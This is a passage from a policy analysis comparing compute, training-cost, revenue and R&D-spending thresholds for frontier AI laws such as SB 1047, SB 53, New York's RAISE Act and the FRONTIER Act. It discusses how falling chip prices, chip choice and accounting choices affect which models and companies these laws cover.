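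The stronger argument for a cost threshold is that a fixed number of operations becomes affordable to more developers as chips improve. At the recent rate of improvement, about 1.5-fold a year, the 10²⁶ FLOP that cost $205 million in November 2026 would cost less than $100 million by late 2028 and about $10 million by 2034. A law with only a compute threshold would then cover fairly small companies, unless somebody changed it.

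In October 2026, a draft federal bill written by Anthropic leaked. David Sacks, an investor who became the Trump administration's AI adviser in 2025, attacked its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. He predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A minimum training cost like the one in SB 1047 would have largely addressed his objection.

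### Falling prices and creative accounting

The main objection to a dollar threshold is that, as prices fall, it exempts models that are as capable as expensive ones from two years before. CNAS and Amodei estimate that the cost of training a model to a given capability falls about fourfold a year. A model just over the $100 million threshold could have an equally capable successor for $25 million a year later and for about $6 million a year after that. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar figures with inflation every year, slightly widening the gap between the threshold and the cost of an equally capable model.

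A training-cost threshold suits a law aimed at capabilities nobody has seen before, because the law needs to cover only the first developer to reach them, and that developer usually spends the most. It is less suitable when the danger comes from a fixed capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The tenth company to reach that capability is as important to cover as the first, but may spend too little to meet the threshold. SB 1047's threshold fit its purpose poorly because the bill's list of critical harms included mass casualties from such weapons.

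Developers could also influence the price. On H100s, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic would have cost $93 million at the one-year contract rate of March 2026 and $117 million at November's rental price. Since both bills fixed the price at the start of training, the same model could have been exempt or covered depending on the month training began. The choice of chip matters even more. At reported B200 prices, a 16-bit run of this size would have cost between $114 million and $294 million, and a developer would have had an incentive to judge the low prices reasonable.

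The original RAISE Act's phrase "final training run" left room for another dispute, because a developer could have argued that it meant only pretraining. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, that reading would have excluded the cost of generating attempts, which added 40 percent to the cost of pretraining. New York's amended law settles this for compute by explicitly including reinforcement learning.

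### Research and inference outside the test

A threshold that counts only the final training run leaves out most of what a developer spends to make a model more capable. Final runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. Denain and Wu observe that people who discuss compute thresholds often mean the final run, although developing the model costs far more. Counting research spending would be complicated, because a developer could assign shared experiments to a model the law already covered to help keep other models below the threshold.

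The thresholds also leave out inference, although more of it can make a model more capable. The original RAISE Act required developers of covered models to consider in their testing whether someone could misuse a model by running it with more computing power, but extra inference could not bring a model under the law.

Cheap, capable models are already common. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain, a tenth of the American threshold, and would have cost around $23 million at November 2026 prices. It might fall below even the EU's threshold, since its estimated compute before post-training is slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP.

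### Thresholds that someone can adjust

One response to these objections is to let a regulator update the thresholds. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have revised the compute thresholds every year from 2027, considering, among other things, the compute used to train models likely to cause critical harm. But Inside Global Tech notes that the agency could not have changed the dollar threshold.

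That would have severely limited the agency. At November 2026 prices, $100 million buys about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP to match the EU's, models trained with between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would still have been exempt because they cost less than $100 million. This exempt range would have widened as compute prices fell.

Later American laws are harder to adjust. SB 53 would have let California's attorney general change its definitions, but the legislature removed that power, again to satisfy opponents. In New York, a new state office will recommend updates in annual reports from 2028, but the legislature would have to adopt them. The European Commission, by contrast, can change its threshold without a new act of the European Parliament. Companies reasonably object to flexible thresholds, because training takes months and they need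 to know in advance which rules will apply. A yearly revision that covers only training runs started afterward would address most of that concern.

### Testing the developer instead

California and New York instead left cost out and based their thresholds on the company's revenue. Accountants already audit revenue, so nobody has to estimate what the computing power would have cost to rent. Revenue also shows whether a company can afford to comply. Both states count affiliates' revenue, so a large company cannot avoid the law by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

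Revenue is a poor measure of risk, though. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 while earning almost nothing, and a company like it would avoid the stricter duties however large a model it trained. Using the previous year's revenue also delays coverage. Z.ai earned less than $30 million in the first half of 2025, but its annualized revenue reached $1.6 billion in August 2026. If it had released a model above 10²⁶ operations in California that month, it would still have counted as a small developer.

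The FRONTIER Act's spending test responds faster and counts research as well as final training runs. If Z.ai's research and development expenses grew steadily through 2025, they came to about $1 billion in the two years to June 2026, enough to reach the July bill's threshold for large developers. The test would still not cover a company like Inflection, because it also requires $50 million in revenue. Companies would also regain some room for creative accounting, since they have to decide which salaries and chips count as AI development.

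These developer tests apply only after a company has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, so they miss capable models that take less compute. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic earned 34 times the state revenue threshold, yet most of the models it released that year were too small to count as frontier models in California or New York. A test based on the developer alone would cover those models, but it would also cover a large company's minor models, and legislators would need another way to exempt those.
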